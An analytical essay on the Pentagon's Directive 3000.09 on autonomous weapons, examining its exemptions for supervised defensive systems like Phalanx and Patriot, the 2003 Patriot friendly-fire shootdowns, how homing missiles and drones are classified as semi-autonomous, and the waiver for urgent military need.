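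A contractor's engineer told John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for more than 35 years, that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley (2017) points out in *Patriot Wars* that people would tolerate a lot of risk in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace, and the Army's first guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. Crews turned it on in the 1991 Gulf War because they could not handle every step of intercepting a ballistic missile fast enough by hand.

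Both systems are autonomous weapons under the directive, even if their crews usually approve each shot. A weapon with any autonomous mode cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, and Scharre gives Patriot as an example of a weapon with such modes. Both systems entered service long before the directive, so the exemption matters mainly for upgrades and successors.

### The conditions for defensive weapons

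Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) exempts operator-supervised weapons that attack "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", but only if they are protecting an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board.

A weapon counts as supervised if it is designed so that operators can stop an engagement in time, even if the weapon malfunctions. Phalanx and Patriot both meet this definition. But the definition sets no minimum reaction time, and a Phalanx crew may have only seconds. The exemption also does not require operators to have enough information to recognise a mistake.

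The 2023 text takes its definition of "materiel" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. Scharre explains that it means equipment, as opposed to people, and lists aircraft and vehicles among the objects it covers. A crewed aircraft therefore almost certainly counts. The Department of Defense's 2012 text was more direct, exempting supervised weapons "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The exemption depends on what the weapon selects, even if people die when it hits. The rest of the directive's paragraph supports this reading, since it expressly limits the exemption for jammers and similar weapons to non-lethal force but doesn't limit the defensive exemptions in this way.

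The distinction between targeting objects and targeting people becomes rather artificial for Phalanx, which can also engage helicopters and small, fast boats. Shooting at an open speedboat is hard to separate from shooting at the people in it. The exemption would still apply because the gun would select the boat, whereas a gun that recognised the people on deck and aimed at them would need the senior review.

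The directive does not define "local defense". The term is easy to apply to a gun that protects its own ship, but harder to apply to Patriot. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the coalition wanted its Patriots to defend large areas and intercept missiles at high altitude in case the missiles carried chemical warheads, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense. A Patriot beside an air base fits the exemption well, but one that protects troops spread over a desert fits less well because the troops may not be at an "installation". The Department of Defense's flow chart for officials deciding on exemptions leaves out the word "local", so someone who relied on it alone could exempt too much.

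The attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack, with more incoming targets than the defenders can handle. A single ballistic missile qualifies because it is time-critical, but a lone aircraft far from the base might not. The exemption depends on the intended use, so the same Patriot could be exempt when it defends against missiles but need a review if the Army planned to let it hunt aircraft automatically.

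### What the 2023 text added

| Weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised weapon on the ship or base it defends, against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship or base from another location | Review | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Review | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon that selects people as targets | Review | Review |
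| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |

The new exemption for "networked defense" lets a crew on one ship supervise a launcher on another, or a crew at a base supervise one several kilometres away. Scharre notes that the old rule kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. A remote crew depends on a communications link instead. Operators must be able to intervene even after a failure, and the directive counts jamming and lost communications as failures, so a remote launcher that kept firing after losing its link would arguably not be operator-supervised. The safest design would stop firing when the link drops, but this could leave the base undefended while an enemy is jamming the link.

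The exemption for uncrewed vehicles, in paragraph 1.2.d.(3), is looser. An operator must still supervise the weapon, and it may attack only equipment, but Scharre points out that the exemption is not limited to local defence or to time-critical or saturation attacks. The Navy could put Phalanx on an uncrewed ship and let it fire automatically at a slow boat that was getting too close. The same use on a crewed ship might need a review, even though sailors on board would be at risk. The 2023 text does not explain the difference.

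### Jammers and other non-lethal weapons

Paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and it does not require an operator to supervise them. The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. A jammer that detects and blocks drone control signals would normally qualify, even without an operator supervising it.

If a jammer disrupted a passenger aircraft's navigation, its force would be non-kinetic but might not count as non-lethal. Lasers are another difficult case, because the directive does not define "kinetic". A laser fires no projectile, but it can burn through a drone. A service would have a stronger case if it kept the laser under supervision and claimed the exemption for defensive weapons instead.

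### Who decides that a weapon is exempt

As with the radar-hunting drone, the service that wants the weapon decides whether it is exempt and is supposed to document the decision at both stages. Before 2023, nothing in the acquisition process required the service to consider whether the weapon was exempt. Under paragraph 2.2.b, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must now put this requirement in acquisition guidance, however the service buys the weapon. Scharre describes this as a box to check and thinks it will help keep weapons from being overlooked.

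A useful record for a new Phalanx would cover who can stop the gun and how fast, which targets it can select, and what it is defending. The directive does not require this much detail, and a weak claim to an exemption could go unnoticed because nobody outside the service has to check it.

Paragraph 2.12.c requires combatant commanders to make sure that, once an exempt weapon is fielded, nobody uses or modifies it in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval through the senior review. If a commander moved a land-based Phalanx from a base to a roadside and set it to fire automatically at passing vehicles, the exemption would no longer cover it. This is a real limit, but commanders have to apply it themselves, possibly during a battle, and it relies on undefined terms such as "local defense".

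### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot missile systems shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Both incidents predate the directive, but they show that a weapon can kill friendly forces even under human supervision.

Just before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) listed several causes. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power. The battery's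 communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew knew little about other air traffic.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and its training had emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

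After this, commanders tried to add a safeguard by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired at once. The interceptor searched for the missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

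*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reported a different account from Central Command, in which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account explains more, because the published summary did not say how the operators had mistaken a jet for a missile. In both accounts the people in charge believed the computer, and both may describe the same order, which Hawley says amounted to an order to fire.

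*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the Iraq war, 2 of them against friendly aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This procedure made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only 9 missiles amid 41,000 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

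### Is supervision a good safeguard?

Both shootdowns would probably have fallen within the defensive exemption, though it is unclear whether they counted as "local defense". The targets were thought to be missiles, the threat seemed urgent, and operators could intervene. That ability to intervene is the exemption's main safeguard, and it failed to prevent either shootdown.

Hawley thinks such failures are predictable, and he had warned the Army about them in an unpublished 1992 paper. People who watch a machine that is nearly always right are bad at spotting its rare mistakes. The general who asked for his investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, and that it may be unreasonable to expect even a better-trained crew to supervise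 it reliably.

The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar errors recurred in tests when events departed from the script. In its report for 2013, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements.

The directive addresses some of this, because its general rules on testing, controls and training still apply to exempt weapons. If the services followed these rules well, they would do more than an off switch to prevent another Tornado incident. But exempt weapons skip the senior review, which would have required three people from outside the services to check that the rules had been followed well.

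Sharing information between units could help prevent mistaken attacks or contribute to them. The crew that shot down the Tornado was cut off from other units, and the Defense Science Board wanted air defences to share more information. But in the F/A-18 shootdown, according to Central Command, sharing information spread the same mistake to three groups of operators.

The argument for automatic fire is still strong. A crew that had to approve every shot could lose a ship to a salvo of missiles, and Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against such attacks. He warns that operators can also trust a system too little and hold it back when speed matters. In 2003, the Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened their assigned areas. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Friendly fire also occurs with systems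 other than Patriot. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) lists several recent cases, including an F-16 that another US aircraft brought down on 4 December 2026, and does not attribute them to automation.

This argument shows that the Pentagon needs automatic defences, but not that they should be exempt from the review. The better reason for the exemption is that the services have used Phalanx and Patriot for decades and know a lot about how they fail, so approval from three more officials might add little. That reason is much weaker for a new weapon whose software identifies targets in an unfamiliar way.

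### Counter-drone weapons and the 2026 memo

Many new counter-drone weapons fit the exemptions easily. In July 2026, *Catching up on the Pentagon's latest drone moves* (Brest, 2026) reported two Pentagon agreements for directed-energy weapons that could attack drone swarms. Such a weapon would not need the senior review if a crew supervised it at a base and used it against a swarm attack.

It is less clear whether other uses are exempt. A single drone that photographs a base for an hour is neither a saturation attack nor obviously a time-critical one, so a supervised gun intended to shoot it down automatically might need a review, while an automatic jammer would not. The exemptions leave a bigger gap for soldiers on foot, who are neither an installation nor a platform. An automatic gun that protected a foot patrol from drones would therefore seem to need the review, although the same gun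 on the patrol's truck could be exempt when it defended the truck.

Hegseth has since tried to speed up the other approvals that counter-drone weapons need. In a memo of 28 September, he told officials to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), officials who refuse a request must send their reasons to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If officials do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

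Neither account mentions Directive 3000.09, and nothing they report changes its exemptions. The memo still matters for exempt weapons, because they go through ordinary safety and legal checks instead of the senior review. Avoiding duplicate safety reviews seems sensible. The pressure to approve is riskier, because an official must now justify a refusal to the task force responsible for getting these weapons into use.

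The memo's effect on a counter-drone weapon that does need the senior review is less clear. The directive gives the three officials no deadline, so the 30-day rule would be a big change if it applied to them. A corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, does not settle this. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the correction dropped a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. The surrounding text was about legal support, so the phrase more likely meant a check by lawyers than the second senior review.

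## The semi-autonomous category, tested on homing missiles and drones

A weapon that the Pentagon intends only for semi-autonomous use is exempt from the senior review, even if it attacks people and nobody can call it back. The other exemptions are narrower. Phalanx is exempt because a crew supervises it and it selects only equipment as targets, but paragraph 1.2.d.(1) sets neither condition for semi-autonomous weapons. For most new missiles and attack drones, whether the three senior officials review the weapon depends on whether it counts as semi-autonomous.

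Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons, wrote that the exemption gives semi-autonomous weapons a green light for immediate development and use. This slightly overstates the exemption, because these weapons still need a legal review and must meet the directive's general rules.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The glossary in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is meant to do "once activated", that is, after the crew launches it or switches it on. The weapon must be "intended to only engage" targets that a human operator has selected, which can be "individual targets or specific target groups". Because the definition depends on intent, a missile that hits the wrong ship because of a fault is still semi-autonomous.

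The glossary's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. The operator doesn't have to choose among the group's members. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the sensor fuzed weapon, a bomb that releases several smaller munitions over a group of tanks. Each munition has its own seeker and homes in on a tank, and no person decides which munition hits which tank. The weapon is still semi-autonomous because a person chose that particular group of tanks. Choosing only a type of target, as the operator of the radar-hunting drone does, would not be enough.

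The entry then lists what the machine may do alone: acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the ones already selected, time the shot and home in. Leaving the choice of target to a person and the rest to a machine is an old practice. According to CNAS (2021), the American air-defence system SAGE combined radar reports from around the country into tracks in the late 1950s and showed operators which defences could reach each target, and the operators then ordered the attack.

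The list is open-ended, so a weapon can also do other things on its own. Allen at CSIS mentions a Pentagon official who wanted AI to optimise the flight of hypersonic missiles. That would make the missiles more autonomous in the everyday sense without changing their category, because the directive's threshold concerns only selecting and engaging targets.

The only decision the operator must keep is which individual target or specific group to attack. The 2012 text defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and the 2023 text changed this to the "identification" of a target for engagement. The old word was clearer, because under the new one the machine may identify potential targets but may not identify targets for engagement, and software that recognises an enemy tank arguably does both. However, the entry also says the operator must retain control over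 "the decision to select", so a person still has to decide.

Neither version explains how the operator must specify the target. Gubrud asks whether a name, a type, a location, a description or a pattern of behaviour would be enough. The 2023 text rules out a type on its own but doesn't settle the rest. An order to hit "the vehicle that just fired at us" probably identifies an individual target, but the glossary doesn't make this clear.

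### A missile that finds its target after launch

Suppose a US pilot sees an aircraft on radar, too far away to identify by eye. The pilot considers its speed, its altitude and whether it answers an electronic friend-or-foe query, decides it is an enemy, and fires a homing missile. The target is beyond the range of the missile's seeker, so the missile flies to a point in the sky, switches the seeker on and attacks an aircraft that matches its target profile. The missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot selected an individual target. If the pilot had fired several missiles at a particular flight of enemy aircraft, the flight would be a specific target group and the missiles would still be semi-autonomous.

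The missile in this example has no data on the particular aircraft that the pilot chose. If an airliner were in the seeker's view when it activated, the missile might attack that instead. The definition relies on procedures to address this risk. It covers "lock-on-after-launch" munitions if their users follow tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the "acquisition basket", the area the seeker can see when it activates. Hitting the right aircraft therefore depends partly on the pilot's training and timing. Lipton (2023) quotes Scharre's comparison of a homing missile to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect".

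If the pilot fired the same missile into a patch of sky to see whether anything was there, nobody would have selected the target, so the missile would be functioning as an autonomous weapon with unchanged hardware. Horowitz's hypothetical missile with a computer-vision seeker would likewise be semi-autonomous if the pilot fired it at a particular aircraft and autonomous otherwise.

Scharre and Horowitz argue that crews have little reason to use most homing missiles this way. They compare the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A crew that fired it without a particular radar in mind would probably waste it. The Harpy flies at 185 kilometres per hour and has a range of 500 kilometres, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours.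 This longer flight time lets its crew launch it without knowing of any particular radar, even if its seeker is no more sophisticated than HARM's.

### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), carried by Navy F/A-18 fighters and Air Force B-1 bombers, is harder to classify because it can navigate through a group of ships. According to DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, the missile flies to an initial point by GPS, then uses its own sensors to locate, identify and home in on the target.

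The dispute began with a missile test off southern California in 2013. A B-1 launched the missile, and the crew directed it until the missile cut contact about halfway to its destination. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) reports that it then "decided which of three ships to attack" and hit an unmanned freighter. In December 2013, Gubrud asked officials whether the missile was an autonomous weapon and got no answer. Markoff later obtained confirmation that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous.

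In these invented examples, whether the missile that "decided which of three ships" to hit counts as semi-autonomous depends on the crew's order. It does if the crew had chosen the freighter in advance and the missile only had to recognise it among the others, but not if the missile selected the target itself.

| Crew's order | Who selects the target | Specific target group? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
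| Hit this destroyer, last seen here | The crew | Not needed, as it is an individual target | Semi-autonomous |
| Hit the largest ship in that enemy flotilla | The crew selects the flotilla, and the missile picks the ship | Yes | Semi-autonomous |
| Hit any destroyer of this class in this area | The missile | No, a type of ship | Autonomous |

The Pentagon's classification is correct if crews give only the first two kinds of order. Official descriptions suggest this is the plan. In an earlier DOT&E account, the crew launches the missile "against a target ship", and *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page from the Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), describes "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" that pinpoint specific targets.

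The same page also shows why critics worry. The missile can work from "less-precise target cueing data", so the crew may know only roughly where the ship is. A warship at 30 knots can cover about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so the missile may have to search a large area and sort through other ships. The sentence about lock-on-after-launch munitions doesn't fit this well, because it relies on procedures to keep other targets out of the seeker's view, while LRASM's sensors are there partly to tell ships apart. LRASM can still qualify under the general definition, which lets the weapon identify targets as long as an operator selects them. Scharre and Horowitz likewise consider any weapon semi-autonomous if it uses target recognition only to find the target that a person chose.

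Gubrud replies that recognising a ship is a decision. The missile compares its sensor readings with stored data, calculates how well they match, and attacks if the score is high enough. Bad weather or enemy countermeasures can distort the signal, and designers can't require a perfect match because the missile would then never hit anything. He therefore thinks that calling the target "selected" hides the missile's decision about whether a ship is the target, which is the decision that matters most to people on a nearby cruise liner.

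He is right that the missile makes a consequential choice, but so does any homing missile with two aircraft in view. The directive treats a wrong match as a failure that designers and testers must make unlikely, not as a reason to put the missile in another category. This approach relies heavily on testing. DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2024 that the LRASM 1.1 version had so far been fired live only in benign conditions, while more realistic conditions were simulated. It did not have enough data to judge how effective the missile would be in operations. The Navy had fielded the missile in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began.

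The next version, LRASM C-3, will have a longer range and a communications link that reaches beyond the line of sight. The extra range could lengthen the time between the crew choosing a target and the missile searching for it. The link might make up for this if it lets the crew send the missile newer information.

### A drone that finishes its attack after jamming

Suppose the US Army buys a small attack drone like those used in Ukraine. An operator watches its video feed and marks a truck on the screen. A few seconds later, jamming cuts the radio link. The drone tracks the truck with its own camera and dives onto it. This drone is semi-autonomous because the operator selected an individual target before the link went down. It does not matter that the operator can no longer stop it, since the same is true of most homing missiles.

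According to Just Security, operators mostly piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, and gave up control only for the final dive. The guidance system could pursue a selected target even without a link to the operator.

A semi-autonomous drone can decide more for itself when its operator selects a group of targets instead of a single one. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and that the drones could correct their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with computer vision, and detonate on impact. Under the Pentagon's definition, a particular row of parked bombers would be a specific target group, and a drone that picked one bomber from the row would still be semi-autonomous. A drone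 told to find any bomber on any airfield in the region would be autonomous.

The drone is hardest to classify when it loses sight of its target. Suppose the truck drives into a wood and two similar trucks come out. If the engineers programmed the drone to attack either one, it would be selecting a new target and would count as autonomous. If they programmed it to stay with the original truck but its software misidentified which one that was, it would be a semi-autonomous drone that had failed. When the drone can no longer identify its target with confidence, it has to break off the attack, because without a link it cannot receive further input from an operator.

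An observer on the ground could not tell whether the operator or the weapon had selected the target. Just Security mentions Turkey's Kargu-2, which a 2021 United Nations report linked to attacks on retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had worked without an operator, while the manufacturer says that an operator is meant to carry out its strikes. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

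### One drone with two settings

A hypothetical version of the Army's drone has two settings. In the first, it attacks only targets that an operator has marked, which makes it semi-autonomous. In the second, it flies to an area and attacks any vehicle that matches a stored list of types. This setting falls outside the semi-autonomous category because the drone selects the individual targets, and a list of types is not a specific target group.

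If the Army intends to use both settings, the whole weapon is autonomous and needs the senior review, even if soldiers rarely choose the second one. Paragraph 1.2.c expressly covers weapons with both kinds of mode.

It is less clear whether the drone needs a review if the Army buys it and promises never to use the second setting. Scharre reads the 2023 text as requiring a review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, but the wording is a little looser. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons without any mode in which they "are intended to function" autonomously, and one step in its flow chart is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. An Army lawyer could argue that a mode nobody plans to use doesn't count. This matters in practice because the Altius drones can reportedly fly a whole mission unaided, although their operators make the final decision.

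Scharre's reading is safer when soldiers can change the setting from a menu, because a soldier could do so in seconds during a battle and take the weapon outside its exemption. The Army's case for an exemption would be much stronger if the manufacturer had removed the second setting from the software, because restoring it would be a modification that needs its own review.

### Should capability decide instead of intent?

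Gubrud would drop the question of intent and call a weapon autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention, whether or not it does what its operator wanted. By this test, the air-to-air missile, LRASM and the jammed drone would all be autonomous. A weapon that did everything except give itself the final "Go" would be "nearly autonomous". He suggests requiring an accountable operator to take a deliberate action before each attack by such a weapon, with an encrypted record to prove it.

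Gubrud's test is attractive because engineers can check what a weapon does, whereas intentions can change overnight. He thinks the Pentagon's boundary will fail as machines make more complicated decisions in the name of carrying out human intentions. If a person only has to name the target, he writes, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. The directive's limits on time and area rule out the most extreme version of this.

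Scharre and Horowitz answer that such a test would cover weapons that armed forces have used for decades. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, for example, would count as autonomous because it ran straight for 400 metres and then homed in on the sound of a ship's propeller. They argue that a rule this broad would miss what is new, and could ban weapons whose precision has reduced civilian casualties. They would prefer that the definitions of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons both refer to intent, so that an autonomous weapon would be one that "is intended to" attack targets no person has chosen. The Pentagon did not adopt this in 2023, and its definition still covers any weapon that "can" do so.

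Their argument works better against a treaty ban than against a change to the directive. The directive only requires a review of autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could exempt old homing missiles even from that, as it does Phalanx. The exemption could cover weapons that search for only a few minutes over a small area. Gubrud himself suggests listing kinds of existing weapons that meet his definition but that a treaty would still allow.

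Such limits would be somewhat arbitrary, since a short search over a crowded harbour could be more dangerous than a long one over open sea. But they would help where intent is least reliable. A crew that ignored the procedure for HARM would probably waste the missile, so the missile's own limits discourage misuse. If the weapon can search on its own, ignoring the procedure might sink an extra ship, and only the procedure guards against that. Capability should therefore count for more as weapons get better at searching.

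### Mines that release torpedoes

A semi-autonomous missile is exempt only from the senior review, but the directive does not cover mines at all. An ordinary mine selects its target in the crudest sense, by exploding when something sets it off. Scharre and Horowitz explain that discussions of autonomous weapons usually leave mines out because they are simple and predictable and stay in a known place.

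That reasoning doesn't apply to a sea mine that holds a torpedo in a capsule. When a ship passes, the capsule opens and the torpedo pursues a nearby target. Nobody selected the ship, and there is no specific target group, so the mine meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz consider it closer to a loitering munition than to a traditional mine. In 2015 they wrote that the US had retired its mines of this type, but that Russia and China still had one in service, the PMK-2.

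If the US Navy wanted a new mine that releases a torpedo, it could argue that the directive does not apply, citing the exclusion that reads only "Mines". An opponent could answer that the torpedo is a guided munition capable of automated target selection, which the directive expressly covers. The glossary has no definition of a mine that would settle the argument.

### The call for sharper definitions

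In July 2026, Just Security called for the Pentagon to update its definitions without overhauling them. The article's main request is for the Pentagon to explain how they apply to current systems, and in particular how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. (It also wants terms that can cope with AI agents that plan operations, which is mostly a question about software that advises people.)

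In the article's test case, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks. Reconnaissance aircraft spotted the formation 20 minutes earlier, so it seems to qualify as a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The article's questions are whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks in the area, and who would be responsible if they attacked unlawfully. According to the article, such a search could break the link with the human judgment behind the original order.

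The existing definition partly answers the question, because the commander selected those tanks and they remain the selected targets after they drive apart. But the drones may not be able to tell them from other tanks. A tank moving at 40 kilometres per hour could be 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search more than 500 square kilometres. If they would attack any tank they found there, the order is in effect to attack a type of target, and the swarm is working as an autonomous weapon. If the commander has good evidence that no other tanks are in the area, the case is more like the pilot's missile, where procedures keep other targets out of the seeker's view.

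The article doesn't propose any wording. A useful definition could set a maximum age for the last sighting and a maximum search area, and state what the weapon must do if the group splits up. The Pentagon could also publish worked examples, ideally including LRASM, since the public learned how it was classified only because a reporter asked.

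## The waiver for urgent military need

Paragraph 4.2 of the 2023 directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second most senior official, to waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon that fits none of the exemptions "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver depends only on how urgently the Pentagon needs the weapon, whereas the exemptions depend on what the weapon does and what it is for.

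### What paragraph 4.2 allows

Any one of four officials may request a waiver: the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or one of the three under secretaries who take part in the reviews. A combatant commander or the head of a service who wants a waiver has to persuade one of these four to request it.

These four officials are also the reviewers, so one who wants a weapon could ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver after a colleague has refused to approve the weapon. The waiver paragraph does not require the official to consult the other three first. The directive's flow chart omits this route and ends at "Do not develop or field the system" for a weapon that fails the review.

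The Deputy Secretary can waive "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c". "This section" is Section 4, which contains both lists of seven checks and the rules on modified weapons. Paragraph 1.2.c sets the basic rule that senior officials must approve the weapon. Breaking Defense interprets the clause as allowing a waiver of either review or both.

The waiver paragraph is a single sentence, and the directive does not define "urgent military need" or require a war to be under way. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have said that the US may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A Deputy Secretary could therefore decide in peacetime that a rival's new weapon creates an urgent military need.

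The paragraph also sets no time limit on the waiver. It does not require the Deputy Secretary to give reasons or publish the decision. Nor does it require the three officials to review the weapon once the emergency is over. A drone that got a waiver in the first month of a war could stay in service for 20 years without a senior review.

### How the clause changed from 2012

The Department of Defense's 2012 text had a narrower clause.

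| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Two under secretaries "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Three under secretaries "or" the Vice Chairman |
| Who decides | Deputy Secretary | Deputy Secretary |
| Ground | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| What can be waived | "The requirements outlined in section 1 of this enclosure" | "The requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c" |
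| Legal review | "With the exception of the requirement for a legal review" | No exception |

The change from "and" to "or" matters if the old clause required the officials to ask together, which is the more natural reading. All three reviewers would then have had to agree to skip their own review, so any one of them could have blocked the request.

The 2023 waiver also drops the word "operational", a smaller change in the same direction. Three months before Ashton Carter signed the 2012 text, he signed *DoDD 5000.71* (2012), a directive on meeting combatant commanders' "urgent operational needs". The 2012 waiver used almost the same phrase, which suggests a need that comes from forces in the field. But the waiver did not cite that directive, so the similarity is only a hint about its meaning.

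One change only fixed the drafting. The old clause waived the guidelines for the review but did not mention the main policy paragraph that required senior approval, so, read literally, it left that requirement in force.

The 2023 clause lets the Deputy Secretary waive everything in Section 4, including the legal review in both of its lists of checks. The weapon still needs a legal review, because paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the services to conduct one under other Pentagon directives, and the waiver does not cover that paragraph. The 2012 directive contained a similar separate duty, and its waiver clause also excluded the legal review from what could be waived.

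A waiver can now remove the senior officials' check that lawyers have finished their work before fielding. It may also reduce the role of the Pentagon's General Counsel, who coordinates on the legality of weapons "submitted in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c", because a service doesn't have to submit a weapon that has a waiver. The General Counsel would still have a general duty to coordinate on significant legal issues.

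### What a waiver leaves in force

The waiver reaches only Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, so the following duties survive it:

- **Human judgment:** paragraph 1.2.a still requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment. The limits on time and area are in the same paragraph, so even a weapon with a waiver may not roam indefinitely.
- **The law of war:** under paragraph 1.2.b, anyone who authorises, directs or carries out an attack must still obey it, along with the rules of engagement.
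- **AI principles:** paragraph 1.2.f still applies them to any AI in the weapon.
- **Training and legal review:** paragraph 2.9 still requires the service to certify its operators and have lawyers review the weapon.
- **Testing:** Section 3 still requires rigorous and realistic tests, however the Pentagon buys the weapon.

Most of the 14 checks in Section 4 have a counterpart in this list. The clearest exception is the check that the weapon's design and the plans for its use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Without that check, protection for bystanders depends on the law of war and the general duty to minimise failures.

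The directive does not make testing a condition for a waiver, so the Deputy Secretary can grant one before any test has taken place. The duty to test continues after the waiver. A summary by the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard could give the impression that testing is a condition for getting a waiver.

Some oversight from outside the service also continues. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering evaluates developmental testing, and the Pentagon's testing office approves test plans for the programmes on its list. But the directive gives neither a veto over fielding. Without the senior review, the service decides whether it has met most of these duties.

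The directive does not explain how a waiver fits with paragraph 2.12.c, which prohibits combatant commanders from using weapons outside the exemptions "without specific approval in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c". A weapon with a waiver has no such approval, and paragraph 4.2 does not list 2.12.c among the provisions it lifts. The sensible reading is that the waiver replaces the approval, since the waiver would otherwise be useless.

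### A drone requested two weeks into a war

Suppose the Army has built prototypes of the radar-hunting drone and fired them on a desert test range. A war starts, and enemy jamming cuts the links to remotely piloted aircraft. On day 14, the combatant command running the war asks for 200 of the radar-hunting drones within three weeks.

The Pentagon has a fast buying route for such requests. *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, lists its rules. The drone would still need the senior review on this route, so the command also asks the Vice Chairman to request a waiver. The Deputy Secretary grants a waiver covering both reviews on day 20.

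The Army no longer has to submit the drone to the three officials or prove to them that it passes the checks. It still has to do most of the work behind those checks:

1. Lawyers must review the drone.
2. Engineers must make sure that it breaks off if it cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area.
3. Testers must try it against decoys, jamming and an enemy who adapts. If it uses AI, they must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram it with new data.
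4. The Army must write procedures for using the drone, and train and certify its operators.
5. The combatant command must use it in a way that fits its design and testing.

The last duty could cause trouble because, if the war is on a busy coast full of civilian ships, tests over an empty desert reveal little about which radars the drone will attack there. Section 3 calls for "rigorous" testing but sets no minimum number of trials and does not state that every test must be complete before fielding. Three officials from outside the Army would normally decide whether the desert tests were enough, but with the waiver the Army decides while a commander is waiting for the drones.

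How much time the waiver saves depends on how much testing the drone has already had. If the Army has tested it thoroughly, the waiver removes a wait for signatures that could otherwise last weeks or months, since the directive sets no deadline for the reviewers. If the Army hasn't done the tests, it still has to do them, and the waiver shortens that work only if the Army tests less thoroughly than it should.

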